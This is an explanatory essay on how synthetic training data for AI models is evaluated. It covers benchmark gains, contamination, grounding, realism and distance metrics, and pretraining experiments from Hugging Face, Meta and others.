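# Evaluating synthetic training data: what benchmark gains miss and what external validation adds

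## Synthetic data, benchmark gains and epistemic harm

Synthetic data comes from a model or simulation rather than from human writing or instrument measurements. It includes machine rewrites of human text as well as text, images and records generated from scratch. AI developers use it when real data is scarce, expensive or private, and they usually judge it only by whether a model trained on it scores higher on a test.

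In a large experiment, the AI company Hugging Face judged synthetic training data by its effect on benchmark scores (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). The researchers had language models rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions. They then trained small language models from scratch, typically on half rewritten pages and half ordinary web text, and defined success as the average score over twelve standard tests. The best collection of plain web text gave an average of 13.77, while a mixture that included pages rewritten as maths problems gave 15.31. The team concluded that rewriting of this kind makes better training data, and released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text (a token is a word or a piece of one).

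The gain is no fluke. When the team repeated a similar comparison from different random starting points, the average typically varied by less than half a point, against gains of about five. But the rewritten text itself is odd stuff. The generator that gave the best results, a small model called SmolLM2, got only 57.3 percent of its equations right, and 23 percent of its "maths problems" contained no digits at all. One sample FAQ on heart monitors defines cardiac output as stroke volume and cardiac output combined. (It is stroke volume times heart rate.)

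Calling this data good because of its average score assumes that the twelve tests resemble what people will use the model for, that they measure the abilities they are meant to measure (construct validity), and that no test questions leaked into the training text. The team searched for shared ten-word strings and found fewer in the rewritten pages than in the original web pages. But rewriting changes wording, so this search will miss test questions that survive in paraphrase, a problem called soft contamination.

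The average also has to be a fair summary. In the maths case, the team's own breakdown shows that scores rose on six tests and fell on six, some of them very slightly. One reading test, SQuAD v2, accounted for about three-fifths of the average gain, while scores fell on two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing the general quality of the data with "benchmark-format alignment", a match between the format of the training text and that of the test.

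### Main forms of synthetic data

A report for the Royal Society adds to the definition of synthetic data that someone builds the model or algorithm to solve a data science task. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) use this definition in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*. The distinction between synthetic and real data is less sharp than it sounds, since software cleans and corrects most measurements. In *Epistemology of synthetic data in Machine Learning*, Bouten (2025) bases the distinction on physical contact, because real data involves some measurement of the system in question, however indirect.

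Rewritten web text, as in the Hugging Face experiment, stays closest to a human source. Generated textbooks are further removed, because a model writes the lesson from a prompt without a source text. Synthetic images and records are another large category. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) describes a Microsoft dataset of faces that are 3D characters with randomised features and lighting, and a project that trained a tumour detector on generated brain scans because there were too few real scans of rare tumours.

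In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 AI practitioners and experts on responsible AI. They found teams using language models to simulate people, either by adopting a persona from some demographic group or by acting as a simulated user, such as a customer in conversation with the system under test. Kapania and colleagues also count as synthetic data the scores that one model gives another model's answers, since human raters used to give them. Several of the practitioners had not thought of those scores as data.

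Synthetic data's distance from a human source is a poor guide to its reliability. Cofone and colleagues argue that the assumptions built into the data matter at least as much. A program that encodes the rules of a game can generate valid games that nobody has ever played. A company that wanted to repair a hiring model trained mostly on men's résumés, as Amazon's was, could generate résumés of successful women. But it would have to assume what those résumés look like, because it could not learn this from its records.

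### Training, held-out tests and benchmarks

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. A model could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers test it on examples they kept out of training. This held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data.

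A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their models. To find the downstream gain from synthetic data, a developer trains the model once without it and once with it, changes as little else as possible, and subtracts the first score from the second.

Developers want to know how a model performs on the target distribution, meaning the cases the model will be used on. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) defines success as lower error on those cases. How well a benchmark represents them depends on where its items came from.

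### Data, phenomena and grounding

A test score is a reading taken with a particular instrument, so it suits the distinction between data and phenomena that Bogen and Woodward (1988) drew in *Saving the Phenomena*. Their plainest example is the melting point of lead. An experimenter takes repeated measurements and gets a scatter of readings, each of which depends on the purity of the lead, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer notices the change. The readings are data, and the melting point, about 327 degrees Celsius, is the phenomenon. The experimenter infers it from the readings, usually by taking their mean, so it need not equal any one of them.

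Bogen and Woodward distinguish data, which depend on the setting that produced them, from phenomena, which are stable and can be detected in different ways. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN found weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, in roughly 100 of some 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. An American group found them in records from electronic detectors, which look nothing like photographs. Bogen and Woodward warn that we should suspect an artifact if an effect appears in only one very specialised body of data. Critics have disputed parts of the distinction, and Woodward (2011) restated and defended it in *Data and phenomena*. The only part that matters for judging a model is the modest claim that a dataset has features that the thing it records does not.

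A model trained on one hospital's X-rays to detect broken ribs might learn what a fracture looks like. It might also learn to associate fractures with a mark that the emergency department's machine leaves in the corner of the image, because patients there often have fractures. Either would raise its score on held-out images from the same hospital. Grounding is the degree to which what a model has learned tracks the real phenomenon rather than regularities of the dataset or of whatever generated it. Synthetic data adds regularities that come from the generator. The remedy is external validation, which means testing on real cases that someone gathered independently of both the training data and the developer's own test set.

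All this assumes that the test's reference answers are correct. These answers are called ground truth, or labels when they belong to single items, and Offenhuber worries that they may also come from a generative model. Offenhuber argues that the quality of wholly invented training data depends on how the data affect the model rather than on what they represent. If a vision model fails on people wearing hats, the developer adds hats to the training images and checks whether the model improves. This is fairly harmless as long as the model is eventually tested on real people wearing hats. But if a model also wrote the labels, the trained model can agree perfectly with its test without being checked against any real case.

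Some practitioners who spoke to Kapania and colleagues used the same or similar models to generate both training and test data, or to both write the test and grade it. *Position* (2026), a paper on ground truth as a human construction, also describes generated data serving as ground truth. It reports that in medical work, experts often review the combined real and synthetic cases to settle the labels. This helps, but experts can't check their label for a generated scan against a real patient.

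### Four epistemic harms

Epistemic harm is damage to what people know or can find out. It can occur even when every benchmark score improves. Four kinds recur in work on synthetic data.

The most direct epistemic harm is false confidence. Kulynych and colleagues imagine a hospital that adds synthetic patients to the training data for its prediction model. The model improves in internal tests but then performs the same or worse on another clinic's patients.

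Synthetic data can also make rare cases and minority views appear less often. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write radiology reports using the output of earlier models. By the fourth round, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. They added no real reports after the start, which is a more extreme setup than most developers use. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when successive generations of models train on model output.

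A generating model may also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the model, so how widely the effect occurs is in dispute.

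Finally, developers can make claims that outsiders cannot check. DatologyAI reported strong results for BeyondWeb, its synthetic training set, without releasing the data. When Niklaus and colleagues tried two of BeyondWeb's prompts, neither beat plain web text. The original claim may have been too strong, or the unreleased data may have made the difference, but outsiders cannot tell which. The remedy is for developers to disclose publicly whether, how and how much synthetic data they used.

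### Two positions on what a gain proves

One view is that only gains on real test data matter. Training data is a means to an end, so bad arithmetic in it is acceptable if the model trained on it answers more questions correctly. The Hugging Face results support this view. Another generator in the comparison, Qwen 3, got 78.9 percent of its equations right and almost always produced an actual maths problem, yet models trained on its output did worse. Choosing between the two generators by checking their arithmetic would therefore have favoured the one that produced worse training data. The team attributes Qwen 3's worse results to monotony, since 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same few characters.

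Realism, meaning how closely synthetic data matches real data in stated respects, is no more reliable a guide. Offenhuber points to research in which deliberately implausible training examples made models more robust. Sometimes the benchmark does match the intended use. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of image generators that follow instructions better after training on machine-written captions. Public test sets of detailed instructions measure this ability directly.

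The opposing view is that a benchmark gain does not test grounding or harm. In *The Synthetic Mirror*, Momha (2025) describes a "verification gap" in which developers cannot fully establish that a model trained on generated data has learned real relationships rather than artifacts of the generator. The result is "artificial confidence", high scores that do not carry over to the real world. Momha supports this mostly with argument rather than measurement. But one expert interviewed by Kapania and colleagues had a concrete version of the same fear, that synthetic test cases that depict minority groups badly will make a system look safer than it is.

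Much of the disagreement is about the test data. If a developer has real cases from the target distribution, even a few hundred, a gain deserves most of the trust that its defenders place in it. But developers often turn to synthetic data because they lack such cases. Even an excellent test of the task would also miss some harms. A model can acquire a preference for cats without getting worse at arithmetic, and an average over a thousand patients barely changes when the model misses the two with a rare fracture. Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply that developers should add more tests, such as a separate score for each group of patients or a control benchmark, which is a second test of the same ability that shows whether the gain extends beyond the first. In doing so, they accept that the original gain was not enough.

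## What a held-out gain and a realism score can each prove

A developer who reports that synthetic data raised a score has compared two models on the same test cases. The conclusions the developer can draw depend on where those cases came from, and Kulynych and colleagues provide a notation that makes this easy to see.

Let P be the distribution that the developer's real data came from, for example the patients of one hospital. The developer draws a base set of records from P and trains a model on it. Call this model B, for base. The developer then builds a generator from some source of information, produces synthetic records with it, and trains another model on the base set and the synthetic records together. Call that one A, for augmented. The cases the model will meet in use come from the target distribution, Q. If L_Q(A) stands for model A's average error on cases from Q, augmentation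 succeeds when

L_Q(A) < L_Q(B)

Nothing in this definition refers to the quality of the synthetic records.

### What a gain on target cases proves

Nobody can compute L_Q exactly, because it is an average over every case the model might receive. The developer estimates it by collecting labelled cases from Q, running both models on them and averaging each model's errors. If the cases are a random sample and neither model trained on them, each estimate is right on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

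A held-out gain can show that a model improved without any theory of how the generator works or why its output helped. Suppose a developer tests on 2,000 fresh target cases and finds that accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent. Chance would typically move that difference by a little over one point, so a gain of six is very good evidence that the model improved at its job, even if the training data was nonsense.

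The developer has to choose the best synthetic dataset using different test cases from those that measure its gain. If twenty datasets are all useless and chance moves each measured gain by about a point, the best of the twenty will typically show a gain of nearly two points. That gain would disappear on a fresh set of test cases.

The more common problem is that the held-out cases come from P, because the developer set aside part of the base data before training. Averaging errors over them estimates L_P, which is fine if P and Q are the same. If they differ systematically, the test can still be informative about performance on Q. Patients at two hospitals have most of their anatomy in common, so a gain at one is some reason to expect a gain at the other. How strong a reason depends on how the hospitals differ, which can't be learned by testing more cases from the first. Kulynych and colleagues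 hold that the test provides no useful information about Q when the two differ systematically, which is slightly too strong.

### Where information about the target can come from

When a developer builds the generator from the base set alone, which Kulynych and colleagues call bootstrapped augmentation, the generator's only inputs are the base set and random numbers. The random numbers carry no information about Q, so any information about Q in the synthetic records was already in the base set. For example, if a hospital's records include nobody over eighty, a generator fitted to them might produce a record with age 85, but it has to extrapolate the rest of that record from younger people.

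Bootstrapped data can still help. A model fitted to a few hundred records tends to fit the quirks of individual patients. Synthetic records fill the gaps between real ones and smooth the model's boundary between, say, high and low risk. This is a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. It can lower the error on P, and also on Q to the extent that the two are alike.

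The benefit of bootstrapped augmentation seems to be small. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which it did about as well as, or modestly better than, methods that need much less computation, such as repeating rare records or interpolating between existing ones. They conclude that developers who promise "more representative" datasets through such augmentation are probably overstating what it can do. A generator fitted to unrepresentative records will reproduce the imbalance and may amplify it, and repeating the process over many generations risks model collapse.

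A generator can add information when its knowledge comes from an outside source, such as another institution's dataset, a causal model written by experts, or a language model trained on a large part of the web. In the Hugging Face experiment, the rewriting models could add things that the original web pages lacked because they had already trained on other text. This is easy to miss because every synthetic page started as a web page, which makes the method look like bootstrapping.

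An outside source helps only if it contains something about Q that the base set is missing. A second hospital with the same kind of patients as the first gives the developer more data but no information about a third hospital's patients. The developer has to know something about Q already to tell whether a source is relevant.

### The circular dependency

Developers use synthetic data when they have too few target cases, and the same shortage keeps them from checking whether it worked. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency and point out that it affects any method of repairing unrepresentative data, not only synthetic data.

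Developers who have too little real data to train a model may still have enough to check one, because checking takes far less. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate the difference with hundreds of cases for checking and thousands for training. A developer with 300 labelled target cases may be unable to train on them effectively, but can use them to compare models A and B. The problem is harder when the developer has no such cases, or so few that holding them back for testing feels like a waste.

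Unlabelled data from the target setting can help train a model but can't be used to check its diagnoses. Kulynych and colleagues discuss work in which Ktena and colleagues trained image generators on collections that included unlabelled scans from the places where the diagnostic model would be used. The resulting classifiers generalised better to new sites. The generator could learn from the unlabelled scans what images from those places look like, but the scans could not be used to test the classifiers because they had no recorded diagnoses. A developer who used the same method without labelled scans from those places would have good reason to expect an improvement but could not confirm it.

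Re-captioning images is the favourable case in their analysis. Text-to-image generators learn from captioned images, but captions from the web are usually short, noisy or barely about the image, so the generators leave out parts of what users ask for. Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model on a curated set of detailed descriptions and used it to write new captions for the training images. Generators trained on these captions followed prompts substantially better than those trained on the original web text.

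This case met both requirements. The curated descriptions added outside information because they mentioned visual details that web captions leave out. Another team had also already built a suitable test, a public collection of prompts called DrawBench. Developers could generate images from these prompts and measure how well the images matched them.

Even so, the test supports a claim about people who write detailed prompts. If most users type three vague words, the benchmark covers only part of Q.

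### A worked example with two kinds of case

In an invented example, a model's accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent on common cases and falls from 70 to 60 percent on rare ones after the developer adds synthetic data.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common cases | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Accuracy on rare cases | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Score with 90 percent common cases | 79 | 83.4 | +4.4 |
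| Score with half common and half rare | 75 | 73 | −2 |

The overall score is an average of the scores on common and rare cases, weighted by their shares. Adding synthetic data raises the score on common cases from 80 to 86 and lowers the score on rare cases from 70 to 60. When 90 percent of cases are common, the overall score rises from 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79 to 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 60 = 83.4. At a specialist clinic where half the cases are of the rare kind, the same two models score 75 without the synthetic data and 73 with it. In general, if w is the share of common cases, the synthetic data changes the overall score by 16w − 10 points, so it helps when common cases make up more than 62.5 percent of the total and hurts when they make up less.

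The 4.4-point gain is real. It would recur however many times the test was repeated on cases with the same mix, and leaked test questions aren't needed to explain it. But it doesn't measure performance at the specialist clinic.

The accuracy gain is also uneven at the original site. Among 1,000 people there, errors fall from 180 to 126 in the 900 common cases but rise from 30 to 40 in the 100 rare ones. The model makes 44 fewer errors overall. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how serious the errors in each group are, but accuracy weights all errors equally.

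A developer who knew the accuracy for each group could calculate the score for any mix of groups by changing their weights. One obstacle is sample size. If one in ten target cases is rare, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 rare ones, and a fall in accuracy on these from 70 to 60 percent would mean 18 right answers instead of 21. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the developer would have to seek out more rare cases.

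The other obstacle is that reweighting assumes accuracy within each group stays the same from one place to the next. That assumption would fail if the model relied on the X-ray machine's mark instead of the fracture. Accuracy could then fall for both common and rare cases at a hospital with a different machine, and no choice of weights would predict the score there.

### How realism scores work

A developer without target cases can still compare the synthetic data with whatever real data is available. In a survey of the field, Islam, Epiphaniou and colleagues treat realism, usefulness for a task and privacy as separate dimensions, and observe that researchers often choose their measures without a clear justification. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) found very mixed practice across 160 medical imaging studies, of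 which 101 reported an automated check of image quality and 50 included the judgement of human readers.

Most automated checks first turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items lie close together as points in a space. For images, the numbers usually come from a neural network trained on other pictures. For a table, putting every column on the same scale may be enough. The later steps all depend on the embedding, so a flaw that doesn't show up in it cannot affect the score.

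Precision is the share of synthetic items that look like real ones. Recall is the share of real items that the synthetic data covers. If a real collection has ten breeds of dog in equal numbers, a generator that draws only flawless poodles has precision near 100 percent and recall near 10 percent. One that draws all ten breeds but puts a fifth leg on half the dogs has high recall and precision of about 50 percent.

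Computing these numbers requires a rule for what counts as looking like a real item. A widely used version from 2019 draws a ball around each real point, just large enough to reach that point's third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of synthetic points that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the fraction of real points that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the synthetic points.

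This version is known to be sensitive to outliers. If the real dog photos include one of a bus, its nearest neighbours are far away, so its ball is very large and may contain the five-legged dogs. A later pair of scores, density and coverage, is meant to fix this. Density counts how many balls each synthetic point falls into, so one oversized ball matters less. Coverage is the share of real points with at least one synthetic point in their ball.

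Distance measures summarise the difference between the two collections in one number. The earth mover's distance treats one distribution as piles of soil and measures the least work needed to reshape them into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and, on the usual scale, runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The Fréchet Inception Distance, long a standard measure for images, compares the centres and spreads of the two sets of points. A group that makes up one percent of the data barely moves a centre or a spread, so a generator can omit the group and still get a low distance.

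In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit they built at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that reports several such measures together. They warn that an image can score well on realism yet show an anatomically implausible structure. One synthetic set of tissue images matched the real ones fairly well on a distance measure, but about 44 percent of its accompanying information was missing, compared with 12 percent for the real set. The team declines to set universal pass marks because what a score means depends on the type of image and the intended use. They are still studying how the measures relate to the performance of models trained on the data.

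### Whether a classifier can tell real from synthetic

Another approach is to train a classifier to separate real items from synthetic ones, then test it on an equal mix of unseen items. If the two kinds are indistinguishable, it will be right about half the time. With 1,000 test items, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55 percent is good evidence that the two kinds differ.

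The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The best possible classifier for telling their samples apart has an accuracy of one half plus half that distance. So if a classifier reaches 75 percent accuracy, the distance is at least 0.5, give or take sampling error.

A classifier's accuracy at telling real images from synthetic ones sets only a lower bound on how much they differ. An accuracy of 50 percent shows that this classifier, with this much training, found no difference, but a better one might. High accuracy doesn't show that the difference matters. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) quotes a researcher's list of telltale signs in generated X-rays, including overly smooth bones and overly symmetrical lungs.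 A classifier might separate real from fake on smoothness alone, which wouldn't show whether smooth bones make the images less useful for training a fracture detector.

People can also judge realism in place of a classifier. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 reviewers with doctorates tried to tell forged laboratory images from authentic ones and were right 50.5 percent of the time on average. The best commercial detector did better. Given one forgery and one authentic image, it would rank the forgery as more suspicious about 79 percent of the time. To the reviewers, the forgeries were about as realistic as images can be, even though they were false and could have changed a study's conclusions.

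### Sanity checks on the scores

Realism scores need to be tested on cases where the right answer is known. *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested twelve scores this way, six of the precision type and six of the recall type. The tests used simple, made-up "real" and "synthetic" distributions that differed by a known amount, and a program checked whether each score behaved correctly.

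In the simplest check, the real data follows a bell curve and the synthetic data follows the same curve with its centre shifted. The team moved the synthetic centre from far on one side of the real one to far on the other. At the ends, the total variation distance is at least 0.99, so an ideal classifier would correctly tell real data from synthetic at least 99.5 percent of the time. A good score should be low at the ends and high in the middle, where the curves match.

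Räisä and colleagues turned this into two criteria. The first was that a score had to rise and fall in the right places, with the middle at least 0.2 above both ends, to show that it worked at a basic level. The second tested whether its values were meaningful in absolute terms, by requiring them to be within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and of 1 in the middle. They used 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points, averaged the results over ten repeats, and required a pass in one, eight and 64 dimensions.

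Other checks added an outlier, removed up to nine of ten clusters from the synthetic data, gave the synthetic data clusters that the real data lacked, or rounded numbers to integers. One placed the real data on a sphere and the synthetic data on a ring around it, then swapped them. Another varied the number of data points but kept the underlying distributions the same. In that check, a score should stabilize once it has 1,000 points.

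All twelve scores rose and fell correctly in the simple shift, but the results after that are poor. In the published results, each score was judged on thirty criteria. Density met the most, with 18, and no recall-type score met more than 13. None of the twelve had stabilized by 1,000 points, and many still changed with dataset size at around 10,000.

The absolute values were especially unreliable, so a reader cannot judge a dataset from its score alone. One precision-type score is supposed to run from 0 to 1, but in several checks its highest possible value in 64 dimensions was about 0.5, which would indicate bad data in lower dimensions. Density is close to 1 for identical distributions, but in some checks it rose to around 200 for distributions that differed.

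Every score also failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because a large shift in one column barely changes the distance between rows. In a table with 101 independent columns on the same scale, two typical rows lie about 14.2 units apart. Shifting one column of the synthetic data by three standard deviations, which for adult height would be about 20 centimetres, increases the typical distance between a real and a synthetic row by only two percent, to about 14.5.

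This failure matters most for grounding because a trained model may use only a small part of the record, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray or a wrong value in the one column that decides a diagnosis.

Räisä and colleagues run their checks on toy distributions, which may not represent real data. They argue that toy cases isolate one problem at a time and have known answers, and that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. They concede that a particular check may be irrelevant or badly designed, but point out that every score failed many checks, so a critic would have to dismiss many of them to defend any one score.

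They agree that a score needn't be perfect to be useful, and say they don't want reviewers to reject new scores for failing a single check. But they argue that users must know which failures apply to their own data, since one relevant failure can make the whole score uninformative.

The replies show that these scores don't certify quality, but they are a weaker objection to using a score to choose between two versions of a generator. The pass rule is strict, because a score that works in one and eight dimensions but not in 64 counts as a failure, and some failures in the rounding check occurred only when the rounding was very fine. Still, choosing a score is awkward in practice. Among the precision-type scores, the paper recommends the 2019 version for spotting missing clusters but advises against it when outliers matter, and real data can easily have both problems.

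Räisä and colleagues suspect that the remedy requires methods that go beyond straight-line distances, perhaps from topology, which describes shapes by features such as connected pieces and holes. They left out one existing pair of topological scores because it was too slow. On a laptop, it had not finished with 1,000 points in two dimensions after 30 minutes, while four of the ordinary scores together took less than a tenth of a second. Even with more tools, one score may not be enough, since *Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data Generated To Augment Small Sample Datasets* (2022) concludes that no single measure reliably captures both the distribution of a small dataset and its structure.

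### Realism for a stated purpose

In November 2026, a team led from Virginia Tech published a tool combining topology and statistics in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), the tool is meant to determine whether generated images could replace patient data in clinical trials of new imaging devices. The team tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with real ones across different radiation doses. Yulia Gel, a statistician on the project, wants a trial on generated images to reach the same conclusion as a trial on patients.

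That is a better standard than general resemblance because it is tied to a specific use. If a trial asks whether a new scanner finds tumours at a lower dose, the synthetic images have to represent tumours and dose accurately, but they can be wrong about much else. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how often the tool would also pass a bad generator, and the announcement doesn't give that rate. A pass would also apply only to the comparison the team made, so it would not show that the same mammograms are suitable for training a model that estimates a patient's age.

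According to William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025), a team of statisticians found systematic gaps between generated and real scans, then designed a transformation that brought the generated scans much closer to the real ones. This is useful, but after a developer adjusts data to close a measured gap, a small gap is expected. A different test is needed to show that the images also improved in ways the original measurement didn't cover.

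Kulynych and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of questions. The holder of the real data can check that the synthetic data gives the same answers to a list of questions, often about every pair of columns, such as how age and blood pressure are related. The user then asks other questions, perhaps about three columns at once, and in general neither party knows whether the synthetic data gives the right answers to those. If the user asked only the questions already checked, the holder could publish those answers instead of the synthetic data.

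Requiring synthetic data to be realistic in every respect doesn't solve the problem. An exact copy of the base set would score perfectly on precision and recall, but adding it to the training data would bring no new information, and sharing it would expose everyone in it. Kulynych and colleagues cite a classic result in privacy research that an attacker can reconstruct most of the secrets in a dataset from sufficiently accurate answers to about as many simple questions as there are people in it. Privacy therefore limits how realistic shared data may be, whatever method produced it.

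### Realistic or not, useful or not

Synthetic data can be both realistic and useful. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau released statistics as synthetic records, with noise added to protect privacy. The records preserve many population counts closely enough for drawing electoral districts, although critics have objected to the method's uneven effects. The records are realistic only in chosen statistics, which are the ones users need.

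Data can also be realistic but useless. The forged laboratory images fooled experts about half the time, but they are worse evidence about the experiment than no image at all.

The machine-written captions improved the image generators because they describe pictures in far more detail than almost anyone on the web does. That detail also makes them unrealistic, so a classifier could probably distinguish them from ordinary web captions easily.

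Shuffling each column of a patient table separately produces data that is neither realistic nor useful. Newborns can end up with forty-year smoking histories, and a model trained on the table could learn nothing about who gets lung cancer. Yet each column still contains exactly the same values as in the real data, so the table would get a perfect score on a realism check that looked at one column at a time.

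## Training experiments: how large the gains are and where they were measured

Synthetic text can make language models learn several times faster, as long as developers mix it with ordinary text. The best evidence comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

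The team compared an unfiltered web crawl with three kinds of synthetic text, all generated by an existing model with 7 billion parameters. The model rewrote some web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like prose and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters based on keywords from the crawl. For each kind, the team trained models on the synthetic text alone and on mixtures that were one third or two thirds synthetic.

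At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than the web-text models, and models trained only on textbook chapters did worse on many kinds of text. A mixture with one third textbook text did better than web text alone, but only after about 20 billion tokens.

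In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style pages was about 30 percent. The team also compared generators of different sizes. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote more useful pages than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style pages were consistently worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that the gains from larger generators levelled off similarly, but at only about 1 billion parameters.

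### What validation loss measures

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't train on. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.30, and one that gives it one in eight has a loss of about 2.08.

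Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, and every token counts, so the measurement is very precise. Kang and colleagues fitted this curve to models trained on up to 100 billion tokens:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β set how quickly the loss falls towards E. The curve predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens to within about 0.4 percent.

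Loss falls more slowly as the number of training tokens grows, so a small fall in loss can match the effect of much more data. Suppose the loss on web text is 2.7 after 10 billion tokens and 2.6 after 100 billion. A mixture that reaches 2.6 after 10 billion tokens learns ten times as fast, but it typically gives the right token a probability only about 10 percent higher. Where the loss curve is steeper, the same fall corresponds to much less extra data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports an experiment that started with 200 million real tokens and added up to 32 rewrites of each document. The loss fell by 0.14, equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much data.

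A speed-up of 5 to 10 times greatly reduces the training needed, but it doesn't make the model 5 to 10 times better.

Kang and colleagues measured loss on 14 kinds of English text from The Pile and on Wikipedia articles from Wikitext-103, both collections assembled by other teams. This is a harder test than holding back part of the crawl, because the synthetic text had to help the model predict text from other sources. But the rewriting prompt asked for prose like Wikipedia's, so some of the gain may come from matching the style of the test text.

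The main thing validation loss doesn't measure is whether a model gets facts right. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, its loss rises slightly on one or two tokens, and averaging over the rest of the paragraph hides the mistake. Some tokens that matter little to readers also affect the score. Kang and colleagues found higher losses on blank lines and on some Danish and Turkish words, because these were common in the test texts but rare in some of the training sets. They would have liked to add benchmarks, since a low loss is not the final goal.

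Their choice of web text also makes the synthetic mixtures look better. They used an unfiltered crawl, which contains a lot of junk, and a good filter might have produced part of the speed-up without any rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues used filtered text, and their results suggest that the choice of web text matters. Pages rewritten in Wikipedia style, mixed half and half with filtered web text, scored 13.14 on their twelve tests. The same filtered text alone scored 11.82, but the best filtered collection, DCLM, scored 13.77.

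### Benchmark gains depend on the comparison

The Hugging Face experiment varied the prompt, the generator and the source text one at a time. Each trial trained a new model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens. The twelve tests covered general knowledge, reading, reasoning, everyday language, maths and tables. The best recipe used SmolLM2 to rewrite web pages as tables, each followed by a question and its answer. It scored 17.18, compared with 13.77 for DCLM.

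A controlled design like this can show that the rewriting caused the gain. Training directly on web pages with low ratings for educational value gave a score of 8.83, while training on highly rated pages gave 11.82. When the team replaced half of the highly rated text with rewritten versions of the low-rated pages, the score rose to 12.99, so the rewritten pages helped more than the highly rated text they replaced.

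Mixing in web text helped here too, raising the score of models trained on pages rewritten as tutorials from 12.32 to 14.30. Most of the improvement was on the tests of everyday language. For maths problems, mixing made almost no difference (15.20 against 15.31).

The best share of synthetic text was always below half and usually near 30 percent in the experiment that measured validation loss, but between 60 and 80 percent in the one that measured benchmark scores. The generators and the web text also differed, so the choice of measure may not explain all of the gap. Still, such a gap would be expected if text written as questions and answers helps most on tests written the same way. The table recipe, which attaches a question to every page, raised the score on the reading test SQuAD v2 by 18.72 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to an average over twelve tests.

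Results for the SYNTH dataset depend heavily on what it is compared with. In *It's All Training* (2026), the company PleIAs and its university partners generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They then trained three identical models with equal computing power, one on SYNTH, one on Wikipedia itself and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model beat the other two by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open questions. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on SYNTH, it scored 10.03, well below DCLM.

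Both results can be right. DCLM is a much broader collection than Wikipedia, and the PleIAs team acknowledges that its models lag on tests of broad web knowledge. The test formats also favoured different models. PleIAs's tests required valid multiple-choice answers, which its two web-trained models couldn't produce until the team gave them extra training in the format. Even then, they stayed at chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues had each model complete a text with the answer, which is closer to what a model learns from web pages. Either comparison alone would give the wrong impression of SYNTH in general.

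### Newer and larger training runs

Synthetic data also helps in much longer runs. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), models trained on about a trillion tokens did best with a mixture of real and synthetic text. The best synthetic share was about 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 percent for one with 6 billion. The researchers tried no share above 25 percent for the larger model, so its best share could be higher. Kang and colleagues had found the opposite trend for question-and-answer text, whose best share fell as models and datasets grew.

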